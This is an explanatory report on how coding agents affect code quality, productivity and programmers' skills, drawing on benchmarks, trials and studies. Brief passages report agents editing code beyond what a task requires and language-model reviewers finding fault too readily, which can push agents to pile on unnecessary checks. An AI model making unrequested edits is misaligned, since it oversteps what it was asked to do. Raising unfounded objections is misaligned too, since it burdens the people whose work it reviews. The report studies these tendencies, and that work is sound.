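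None of the 15 models passed every test on any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, with 14.8% of stages fully correct. These results understate how well the agents did, because one early mistake can cause failures at every later stage. GPT-5.5 passed the tests of the main features at 67% of stages.

The average cost of a stage also rose 2.2 times from the first to the last. Ball doubts that good code will matter once people stop working on it, but the rise may mean that agents need more computing to work with messy code. A bigger program also takes more reading even if it is tidy, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

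### Compared with human code

Orlanski and colleagues ran the same measurements on 473 Python projects from GitHub:

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human projects | 19% | 34% |
| Agents' programs | 44% | 68% |

Only 18 of the human projects were more verbose than the agents' average. The choice of projects doesn't seem to explain the difference, since hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars scored about the same as famous ones with more than 10,000.

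The verbosity comparison is probably a little unfair to agents. The researchers based their patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so they may have missed people's bad habits. Some of the patterns are also trivial, such as writing "a < b and b < c" where Python allows "a < b < c". The erosion score doesn't have this problem, and the gap between agents and people is almost as wide on that score.

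Erosion also rose more slowly in human projects, by a median of about half a percentage point between one sampled version and the next, compared with an average of 2.6 points per stage for agents. But a stage adds a whole feature, while a human change may be tiny, so the difference in erosion levels is more convincing than the difference in speed. Also, nobody had told the agents to write clean code or reviewed their work.

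### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR (2026) asked open-source maintainers whether they would accept agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, roughly up to when Karpathy changed his mind. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. By that estimate, an agent that passes the tests on 60% of problems would have acceptable solutions to only about 30%.

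METR doesn't consider this a basic limit on what agents can do, because the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments and try again. Karpathy's cut from 1,000 lines to 100 happened in that kind of exchange. The result covers only first drafts and counts rejections for any reason, not just bloat.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to address the same question. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and lesser points such as style. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

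One task shows how a working solution can fail. It asks for a helper function to print every warning in the program. Some warnings run to several lines, and Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the helper and printed the others directly to the error output. The user sees the same message either way for now. But if someone later changes the helper to write warnings to a file, only the first line will go to the file, and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer had made bypassing the helper a blocker.

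FrontierCode also checks for the unrelated edits that annoyed Karpathy. A maintainer can list the files an agent may touch, limit the number of lines it may add, and have a language model check that the changes stay inside a particular function. But Lu and colleagues report the results only as part of the overall score, so a reader can't tell how often agents made changes outside the task.

In June, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes, in describing the next version, that the agent works alone, so these are also scores for first drafts.

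### The CLAUDE.md made from Karpathy's list

The popular instruction file that others made from Karpathy's notes is more thorough than the few simple instructions that had failed him. Four Signals' *multica-ai/andrej-karpathy-skills* (2026) lists its four principles:

- "Think Before Coding" tells the agent to reason openly and state its assumptions.
- "Simplicity First" tells it to write the least code that will do the job.
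- "Surgical Changes" tells it to edit only what the task requires.
- "Goal-Driven Execution" tells it to work towards success criteria that tests can verify.

Users can install the file as a Claude Code plug-in or add it to a single project, and it also works in Cursor. Four Signals calls it "Karpathy-vetted" but gives no evidence that he checked the file, and recommends it without any measurement of its effect. The controlled studies below used other instructions, so it is still unclear whether this file makes code simpler.

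*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on real projects that already had instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which does the same job as CLAUDE.md. The files didn't significantly improve the agents' success rates. The agents did follow them, though, and explored the code and tested their work more thoroughly as a result.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared giving agents no context file, a file they always read, and notes they could look up when needed. Claude attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times under each arrangement, for a total of 288 runs. The arrangement made no clear difference to correctness, but the experiment was small and could rule out only effects of more than about 10 percentage points for Claude and 15 for Codex. It could easily have missed a useful improvement, such as a rise in success rate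 from 60% to 65%. Khatri also cites earlier work in which context files made agents faster and less wordy.

Both studies graded the code with tests, so they provide almost no evidence about Karpathy's complaint. If a file led an agent to write the two-line delivery function instead of the 20-line one on every attempt, the agent's success rate would stay the same.

### Telling agents not to write slop

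Orlanski and colleagues did measure the code itself. They repeated their experiment with an "anti-slop" prompt, which lists particular habits of wordy and over-engineered code for the agent to avoid. It isn't an instruction file, but an agent reads both as text before it starts work, so the result should roughly carry over:

| Model | Prompt | Stages fully correct | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
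| GPT-5.3-Codex | Ordinary | 11.2% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 42% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | Ordinary | 10.7% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 28% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | Ordinary | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 21% | 21% |

These are big improvements. With the prompt, GPT-5.5's code was about as verbose as the average human project's and less eroded. So instructions can help, even though Karpathy's "few simple attempts" failed. A detailed list of bad habits may work better than a general request for simplicity.

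But GPT-5.5 also got fewer stages right, 18 instead of 29, possibly because an agent trying to write less code leaves out the handling of unusual cases, which the hidden tests check. The prompt also raised the cost of a stage by 11% to 25%. With the prompt, the code started out better, but only GPT-5.4's was cleaner at the end than at the beginning. A prompt that required a written plan had similar but weaker effects on quality, and cut GPT-5.5's fully correct stages to 8.2%.

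Somebody also has to keep an instruction file accurate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review from August 2026, recommends that teams measure the effect of these files and maintain them as carefully as any other configuration. It acknowledges that an overview file in one of its author's own projects gave three different counts of the same thing.

### A second agent as reviewer

As Cherny suggested, a second agent could review every change and check whether the code could be simpler before a person looks at it. This is easy to try, but there is much less evidence for it than for prompts.

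While preparing FrontierCode's second version, Cognition had agents audit the tasks, and one found a security hole in code that a project's maintainers had already accepted. People confirmed the flaw and reported it. This shows that an agent can find something human reviewers missed, but a single success doesn't show how often agents miss things or raise false alarms.

FrontierCode itself relies on a language model to judge code quality, but Lu and colleagues checked the grading carefully before they trusted it. Each task's author tries to get a good mark for a deliberately bad solution, then writes a good but different solution to check that the criteria don't reject it. The author also writes four solutions that deserve different marks. The team uses ordinary tests wherever it can, and describes written criteria as much harder to get right. A company that only tells a second agent to "review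 this pull request" hasn't checked that agent's judgment in any of these ways.

Orlanski and colleagues cite several studies in which repeated revision introduced faults that tests didn't catch. They list two works on review by language models. Song's *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) is about why extra turns of review fail to improve the checking, and Jin and Chen (2026) describe "systematic overcorrection", in which models judging code against its requirements find fault too readily. Such a reviewer could make bloat worse, because an agent that answers every unfounded objection will add unnecessary checks and special cases.

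Orlanski and colleagues tested only changes to the prompt. Running SlopCodeBench with and without a reviewing agent at each stage would test whether review lowers the erosion scores.

### The newest models

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public ranking, had results for newer models by late November 2026. "Effort" is a setting for how long a model thinks:

| Model | Effort | Stages fully correct | Erosion | Verbosity |
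|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 9.2% | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 70% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 50% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 47% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 70% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 56% | 16% |

Agents' code has become much less verbose since Opus 4.5, the model Karpathy was praising when he wrote his list. At its highest listed effort, GPT-6 Astra writes less verbose code than the average human project contains. Agents have improved less on overgrown functions. At medium effort, both Opus 5.5 and Astra are as bad as Opus 4.5 was, and extra thinking helps but still leaves them well above the human average of 34%. Agents also still find it very hard to build on their own code. The best result is 32 fully correct stages out of 196, only three more than GPT-5.5's.

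The ranking doesn't show which prompt each model was given. Four of its older rows match the runs in which Orlanski and colleagues used the anti-slop or planning prompt, so some of the newer models may have been given similar prompts. Snorkel AI also lists different effort levels for different models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, raised the standard for merging. It draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. The maintainers' own solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Some of the models scored as follows on the two versions:

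| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The leading models lost about 10 points, while the others lost around 20 or more. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in the company's comparison.

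A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% isn't the share of its solutions that a maintainer would merge. The share that clears every blocker must be at least as high as the score, which means Fable 5.2 gets at least about half of these difficult tasks into an acceptable state without any feedback. That proportion is similar to what METR found for the agents of 2024 and 2025, but METR counted only solutions that had already passed their tests, and its problems were much easier.

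Agents have also improved at redesigning bad code when that is the job. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) tests how well they rewrite the live collaboration system of a document editor that kept crashing. Opus 4.7 scored 33.5, Opus 4.8 scored 63 and Fable 5 scored 91, while two senior engineers scored 89 and 96. The benchmark uses a single codebase, so the exact scores don't deserve much weight, but a jump from 33.5 to 91 is unlikely to be chance. It also fits Karpathy's experience that agents can often produce a better design when asked.

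Dead code and unrelated edits are much harder to assess. SlopCodeBench counts duplicates, wasteful patterns and overgrown functions, so it can miss a short leftover function like `flat_delivery_cost`. Its agents also work only on their own programs, so it doesn't test whether they would delete a colleague's comments.

FrontierCode does use other people's code, but version 2.0 makes the right amount of editing harder to define because Cognition added criteria for thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. An agent that followed "Surgical Changes" literally might leave the second bug alone, while an agent trying to be thorough might rewrite code that was fine. Separate scores for missed repairs and unwanted edits would show which mistake the newest models make more often.

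## Does more code by agents mean more finished software?

Coding agents have increased the amount of finished software, but far less than they have increased the amount of code. In the largest study, AI coding tools together raised the number of lines that developers changed about 17-fold, but the number of releases they published by only about 30%. At one company with detailed records, AI raised the number of pull requests per programmer by about half, on a cautious estimate. Both studies count few, if any, of the small private programs that Karpathy said he would never have written without agents, so his larger claim is still hard to test.

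### What "80%" measures

Karpathy's 80% could be a share of lines, edits, tasks or time, and his complaint about bloat shows how much the choice of measure matters. In his example from the thread that bigwheels started, an agent cuts 1,000 lines to 100 when he objects. Suppose he had also written 100 lines by hand that day. The agent's share of the lines would be 91% (1,000 / 1,100) before the cut and 50% (100 / 200) after it. The shorter program does the same job and is better, but a programmer who never asked for the cut could report the higher share.

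The other units can disagree just as much. Imagine an eight-hour day in which a programmer finishes five tasks. An agent writes the code for four of them, and the programmer spends four hours giving it instructions and checking the results. The fifth task is harder, and the programmer spends the other four hours writing it by hand. The day might look like this:

| Unit | Agent | Programmer | Agent's share |
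|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines written | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Tasks | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Separate edits | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Programmer's hours spent on each one's tasks | 4 | 4 | 50% |

Even line counts depend on what is counted. The code that Claude wrote for Cherny in one month amounted to 78,000 lines of additions and deletions, but a net growth of 2,000 lines. His 259 pull requests are also hard to interpret. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* cites another Anthropic employee's comment as a reason to think that many were "quite small, a few lines and bug fixes".

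### A limit on speed

Amdahl's law, which appeared earlier in connection with the order to "add a button", needs another term for the time people spend checking the agent's code. Let w be the share of working time that used to go into writing code, s the number of times faster the writing becomes, and c the extra checking as a share of the original time:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − w) + w / s + c)

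One programmer in the discussion *becausecurious's Shortform* recalled spending "maybe ~40%, often less" of a software job on coding a few years ago. In a 40-hour week, that is 16 hours of coding and 24 hours of everything else. If an agent makes the coding five times as fast, the 16 hours shrink to 3.2. The result then depends on the checking:

| Extra checking | Hours needed for the same work | Overall speedup |
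|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 27.2 | 1.47 |
| 4 hours | 31.2 | 1.28 |
| 8 hours | 35.2 | 1.14 |
| 12.8 hours | 40 | 1.00 |
| 16 hours | 43.2 | 0.93 |

Four hours of checking, a tenth of the original week, would use up almost a third of the 12.8 hours the agent saves. If checking took more than 12.8 hours, the programmer would have been faster without the agent, even if the agent wrote every line. An infinitely fast agent would save only another 3.2 hours.

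Karpathy's situation was different. In the March conversation transcribed in Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, he said that programmers had been "bottlenecked by your typing speed". That could be roughly true of an expert working alone on a side project without meetings, but it describes most programming jobs poorly.

### Work that nobody would have done

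The formula covers a fixed list of work, so it leaves out the additional work that Karpathy considered the main effect. Measuring that effect requires knowing what that work is worth.

METR (2026) tried to separate the two effects in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. It asked them how much more value they created with AI and how long their tasks would have taken without it. Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling* reports median answers of 3 times the speed and 1.4 to 2 times the value.

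A person can give both answers honestly. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on necessary work. She now spends 30 hours on it and 10 hours having an agent build dashboards that would have taken her 100 hours by hand. Without the agent, her week's work would have taken 130 hours, so she is 3.25 times as fast. But she would never have spent 100 hours on dashboards. If they are worth as much to her as 20 hours of necessary work, the value of her weekly output has risen from 40 hours of necessary work to 50, a gain of 25%.

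The survey is weak evidence for the exact figures. Angels Den notes that only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR paid about 70% of the participants. People who like AI were probably more willing to answer. But even these respondents reported a much smaller gain in value than in speed.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from records of Claude Code sessions. In January 2026, the month of Karpathy's notes, estimated time savings on Claude Code tasks ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times for seven of METR's technical staff. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and puts the true productivity gain substantially lower.

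A company's total code output doesn't settle the question either. METR (2026) considered an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic and found two very different explanations for it. Agents may have made writing code at least 23 times as fast, with researchers spending much of the time they save on other work, without which more code is of little use. Or agents may have sped up coding much less, but researchers produce a lot more code because additional code is so valuable.

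### METR's trials with and without AI

A randomised trial doesn't rely on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI. METR ran its first one from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Fortune reported that the result surprised both the researchers and the developers, who had expected AI to help.

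Critics of AI coding still cite this trial, but it ended months before the release of the models that changed Karpathy's mind. It is now useful mainly as history and as a warning about trusting programmers' own estimates.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 codebases. METR (2026) published the results in February:

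| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% drop in time is a speedup of about 1.2 times. Both later intervals include the possibility that AI slowed people down, and METR considers the data unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part at all. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they feared METR would forbid AI on them. One said they avoided tasks that "AI can finish" in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

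For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on them. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimate, though the error is limited because most developers and tasks were unaffected. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took, because they worked on something else while they waited.

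METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models produce "material acceleration". That is probably right, but the measured gains alone are too uncertain to show it, so the conclusion relies on interviews and the likely direction of the error. Paying people more to give up AI for a short time might produce a better trial. METR is considering this, and also giving every participant the same fixed tasks.

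### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools.

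The average developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Over the same period, the share that the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90%. That share alone is a poor measure of output. In April 2026, AI wrote about 40 of each developer's 44 pull requests. Developers had previously written about 21 themselves and now wrote about four, so AI took over roughly 17 and added another 23.

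AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among the developer's coworkers in the same month. This removes the effects of holidays, company policy and anything else that affected everyone. Output rose about 12% when a developer first used AI, and rose further as they used it more. At the level of use in April 2026, the combined effect was to multiply output by 1.46.

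The researchers take 1.46 as their main estimate, but they are more confident of its direction than its size. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and more productive developers may use it more. Two other methods compared adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI. These gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers argue that these methods miss part of a gain that grows over time.

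Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. This supports Osmani's suspicion that the January notes apply better to new projects, though the newer codebases also used more modern technology.

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped largely by using AI reviewers, and the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge, after adjusting for their size. That delay is part of the formula's term for checking, but a count of merged pull requests doesn't include it.

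Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. That is cheap compared with a programmer's time if the pull requests are useful. He and his colleagues could not measure how useful they were, but found that the company didn't have to undo a larger share of them than before.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at later stages of producing finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2025, with activity data up to March 2026. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Developers from the same week would have been a less reliable comparison, because many of them may have been using AI privately.

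The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Supervised agents" work alongside the developer, as Claude Code usually does. The last column also includes agents that work alone and submit pull requests:

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All tools together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
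| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

A release is a packaged version of a program with a version number. Releases by Claude Code users rose 29%, an above-average gain, but their lines of code rose almost elevenfold.

Some of the growth in lines is probably bloat, but bloat alone can't explain why the gains keep shrinking from commits to releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage needs both the output of the stage before it and some human effort. They chose the model's two settings to fit the autocomplete results. If one stage produces A times as much as before and people put the same effort into the next stage, the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

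G = (0.75 / A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the input (A = 2) gives 1.43 times as much output. A tenfold increase gives 1.59 times as much, and so does an infinite one, because human effort is then the limit. Five such steps separate lines of code from releases, and applying the formula at each step gives only about 9% more releases, even with an infinite supply of code.

Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so by this model they must do more than write code. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion because files, commits and pull requests also rose more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes lines. Agents can also summarise changes for a reviewer, and those that work alone can submit the whole pull request. If agents take over more of the later stages, the gap between code and releases should narrow. MIT Sloan quotes Demirer advising companies to look at "where people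 are spending too much of their time".

The estimated gains may partly reflect timing, because people often adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. The researchers found a lasting 23% rise in commits among developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI. Even if Docker caused none of that rise, timing would explain only a fraction of the 109% gain from supervised agents. The figures for releases are less certain because that comparison excludes most developers, who had published none before adopting AI. Releases also vary in size, so a team that publishes monthly could put twice as much into each version without publishing more often.

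Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Monthly additions to Google's store for Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google's Play Store for Android had been declining for years but recovered modestly, from 42,000 to 60,000.

People didn't use the new apps more in total. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads each month's new apps got over the following three months, and the totals were flat or falling in all three stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%.

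Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps mostly fail to reach users and have not helped people find apps better suited to their tastes. The second conclusion is a little too strong. The share of Apple apps that got ten ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%. If the number of new apps rose by more than half, as it probably did, the number that found at least a small audience also rose. Because people's time is limited, total use can stay flat even as some switch to apps they like better. The apps had also been available for only a few months, and finding an audience takes time.

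### Do the results agree?

The figures seem to conflict. METR measured little or no gain, He and colleagues estimate about 1.5 times as many pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues put the combined effect of all the tools at 2.5 times.

Much of the difference comes from who took part. Many GitHub users write code only occasionally, so a few extra commits are a large percentage gain for them. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. The company's programmers were full-time professionals, so they are more like the most active quarter, and their 46% gain in pull requests is fairly close to that group's 62% gain in commits.

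Familiarity with the code also matters. The developers in METR's first group knew their projects very well, which left less for an agent to contribute, and He and colleagues found the smallest gains in old code. The trials also timed tasks that developers had already planned to do, so they could not measure any increase in the number of tasks people attempted.

The researchers disagree about why the gains grew. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their extra output declined and then stabilised while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the newest Opus models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out, so the researchers mostly credit better models. This supports the programmers who noticed a change that winter. By contrast, He and colleagues emphasise accumulated use, but they could not separate its effect from that of new models. When they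 tested an invented model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The timing of the rise among early Claude Code users favours better models as the explanation, but those users had also been gaining experience for months, which may have contributed.

All of these data end by May 2026, before Claude Fable 5 and later models. Agents that need less checking would raise the speedup in the formula, and agents that test and improve a product, as Opus 5.5 did with Willison's strategy game, could help with the later stages. The figure of 1.3 times is therefore not necessarily a permanent ceiling.

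### Software that nobody counts

A program can be finished and useful without a release or any downloads. For example, only one household uses Karpathy's home control centre. In a June post that Willison quotes, Karpathy, by then an Anthropic employee, listed "bespoke single-use apps" among the things he now asked for. He attributed his growing demand to the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper or more efficient.

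The measures above miss most of that software. Demirer and colleagues could see only public projects, and they acknowledge missing software that companies build for internal use. They also required some coding activity at least 11 weeks before adoption, to exclude people who had opened an account just to try an agent. This was sensible for measuring productivity, but it also excludes people who could not program before, who may be the clearest examples of expansion. The study by He and colleagues does cover a company's private code, but an experiment that a developer runs once and deletes may never become a pull request.

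So Karpathy could be right about expansion even though total app use is flat. But the missing software isn't necessarily valuable. Willison quietly retired quite a few of the projects he built over the same holidays. A useful study would ask people to list everything they built with an agent in one month, then check three months later which programs they still used. For single-use apps, it would need another measure, such as what people would have paid for the result.

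### "Productivity theater"

The Decoder reports that Karpathy predicted real improvements alongside plenty of "AI hype productivity theater". He didn't define the phrase, but it seems to mean activity that looks productive and achieves little.

A count of tokens measures how much AI people use, not what they get from it. VibecodedThis' *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* reports that Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of token use after employees gamed it. The story is plausible, since an agent can use tokens on pointless work all night. But the article also wrongly claims that METR's second trial never took place, so it is weak evidence on its own.

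The company that He and colleagues studied is a better test, because its target gave developers a reason to inflate their figures. The easiest way would have been to split one change into several pull requests. The researchers checked for this and for other explanations:

- If people had merely responded to the target, output should have jumped soon after the announcement, including among those who didn't use AI. It barely changed then, and rose as each person adopted AI.
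- Splitting should have made pull requests smaller. The median size rose from 35 lines to 61.
- Padding with trivial work should have shown up as more routine maintenance. Pull requests for new features rose 2.1 times and those for bug fixes 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.
- Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Developers were active on about one more day a month.

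Together these checks make large-scale cheating unlikely. The size check is the least convincing, because agents tend to write more lines than necessary. A developer could split a job in two, let an agent write twice as much code for each half, and still pass the check. The rise in bug fixes is also ambiguous, since the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or introduced by the new code.

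Theater can also happen without cheating, when a team builds, reviews and merges a feature in good faith and counts it towards the target, but no customer ever opens it. He and his colleagues had no data on what customers used. The company presumably has such data, and could compare how often customers use the features it added before June 2025 and those it added after.

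## Must a person still read the code, and will programmers keep the skill?

In the January notes, Karpathy advises programmers to watch their agents closely and admits that he is losing the ability to write code by hand. If spotting mistakes depends on that ability, he will gradually get worse at catching the agents' mistakes. Experiments show that people who let AI write their code often understand it less well, but nearly all of them tested people who were learning something new. There is hardly any evidence on whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. Heavy automated testing can replace much line-by-line reading, but somebody still has to know what the program should do and whether the tests are good.

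### Producing code and judging it

Karpathy isn't very worried about this loss because, according to *LLM Coding Notes*, he sees generation (writing code) and discrimination (reading and judging it) as different abilities in the brain. Writing code involves many small details, mostly of syntax, so he thinks a person can review code perfectly well while struggling to write it. The Decoder reports the reverse, that a good reviewer may be unable to write code. Both could be true, but only Karpathy's version supports his advice to keep watching.

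Psychologists have long known that people usually recognise things more easily than they recall them, which partly supports him. Take this line of Python:

```python
sorted(orders, key=lambda order: order.date, reverse=True)
```

A programmer who is out of practice may forget whether the last setting is `reverse` or `descending`, but can still see that the line puts the newest orders first. If the warehouse needed the orders sorted by delivery date, though, nothing in the line would look wrong. To catch the mistake, the reader would have to work out what should be there instead, which is much more like writing the code. Karpathy's main complaint about agents was that they make subtle conceptual errors like this one.

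In an earlier post, quoted in *Doing and thinking*, Karpathy also described judging as the hard part. He compared creative work to painting, where the painter makes a brush stroke and then looks for a while to see if it helped. He wrote that this judging, which he called discrimination, "can be computationally very hard", and is harder for text than for images.

His experience since January fits his theory so far. In April, after months of typing almost no code, he could still see that agents' code was bloated and explain what was wrong with MenuGen's payments. But a few months is a short test for someone with two decades of practice, and he wouldn't know about any mistakes he missed.

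People may also need to write code to become good judges of it, even if they can stop later. Swizec, in *Just fix their PR*, calls system design "a tacit skill you can only learn by doing", and wants engineers to struggle through fixing their own pull requests even though this slows the team down. The New Atlantis' *Stack Underflow* expects that veterans will keep their instincts but students who give their assignments to Claude will lose their fluency. Both pieces are opinions based on experience rather than research.

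A Hacker News commenter quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) described a "Catch-22" in which using AI well takes experience that people used to get by working without it. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) warns that companies that stop hiring junior developers will have no senior ones in five to ten years. That is too strong, since most of today's senior developers will still be working then, but those who leave would be harder to replace.

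### Anthropic's trial

The best-known experiment on AI and coding skill came out three days after Karpathy's notes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. The researchers randomly gave half the programmers a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could see their code and write the full solution if asked. The other half could use only the instructions and web search.

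Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and the second was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

The AI group scored about 50% and the other group about 65%. Shen and Tamkin call the difference 17%, as does Anthropic in its summary, but the paper's gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. If AI had no effect, a gap this large would occur in only about one in a hundred such trials. The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

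The quiz is directly relevant to Karpathy's argument because it tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which are the skills a person needs to supervise an agent, and did not test writing code. The gap was smallest for reading code, which gives his argument some support, but largest for debugging. If writing code and judging it were completely separate skills, having AI write the code should not have affected these scores. But Karpathy was talking about whether programmers keep a skill they already have, and the participants had not yet acquired it.

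The programmers without AI probably learned more because they made more errors and had to find the causes before they could continue. Their median number of errors was three, compared with one in the AI group, and many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they used the assistant:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time, minutes | Quiz score |
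|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asked it to fix or check code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the others about 69%, which is as good as working without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, and those who ask good questions may have learned more anyway, so the difference doesn't show that asking for explanations solves the problem. The 86% also comes from just two people.

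Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores, so the effort that helps is probably thinking about the code rather than typing it. After a session left Boykis (2026) with "brain fog", she took up a suggestion to rewrite parts of an agent's code herself. Rewriting should work better than copying if it means working out the solution again.

Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Even experienced programmers should therefore expect to learn less when an agent handles an unfamiliar tool. Karpathy was pleased that agents let him expand into this kind of work.

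The trial doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites it as evidence that skills erode and says that people who delegated everything had the steepest decline, but that group scored higher than two of the others. The session also took only about an hour, with the quiz straight afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than their chat assistant, because an agent requires even less of the person.

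### What newer studies add

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website, either with a coding agent that edited their code directly or with a chatbot that left them to write or adapt the code themselves. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that the agent users did substantially worse on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. With an agent, novices produced code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well.

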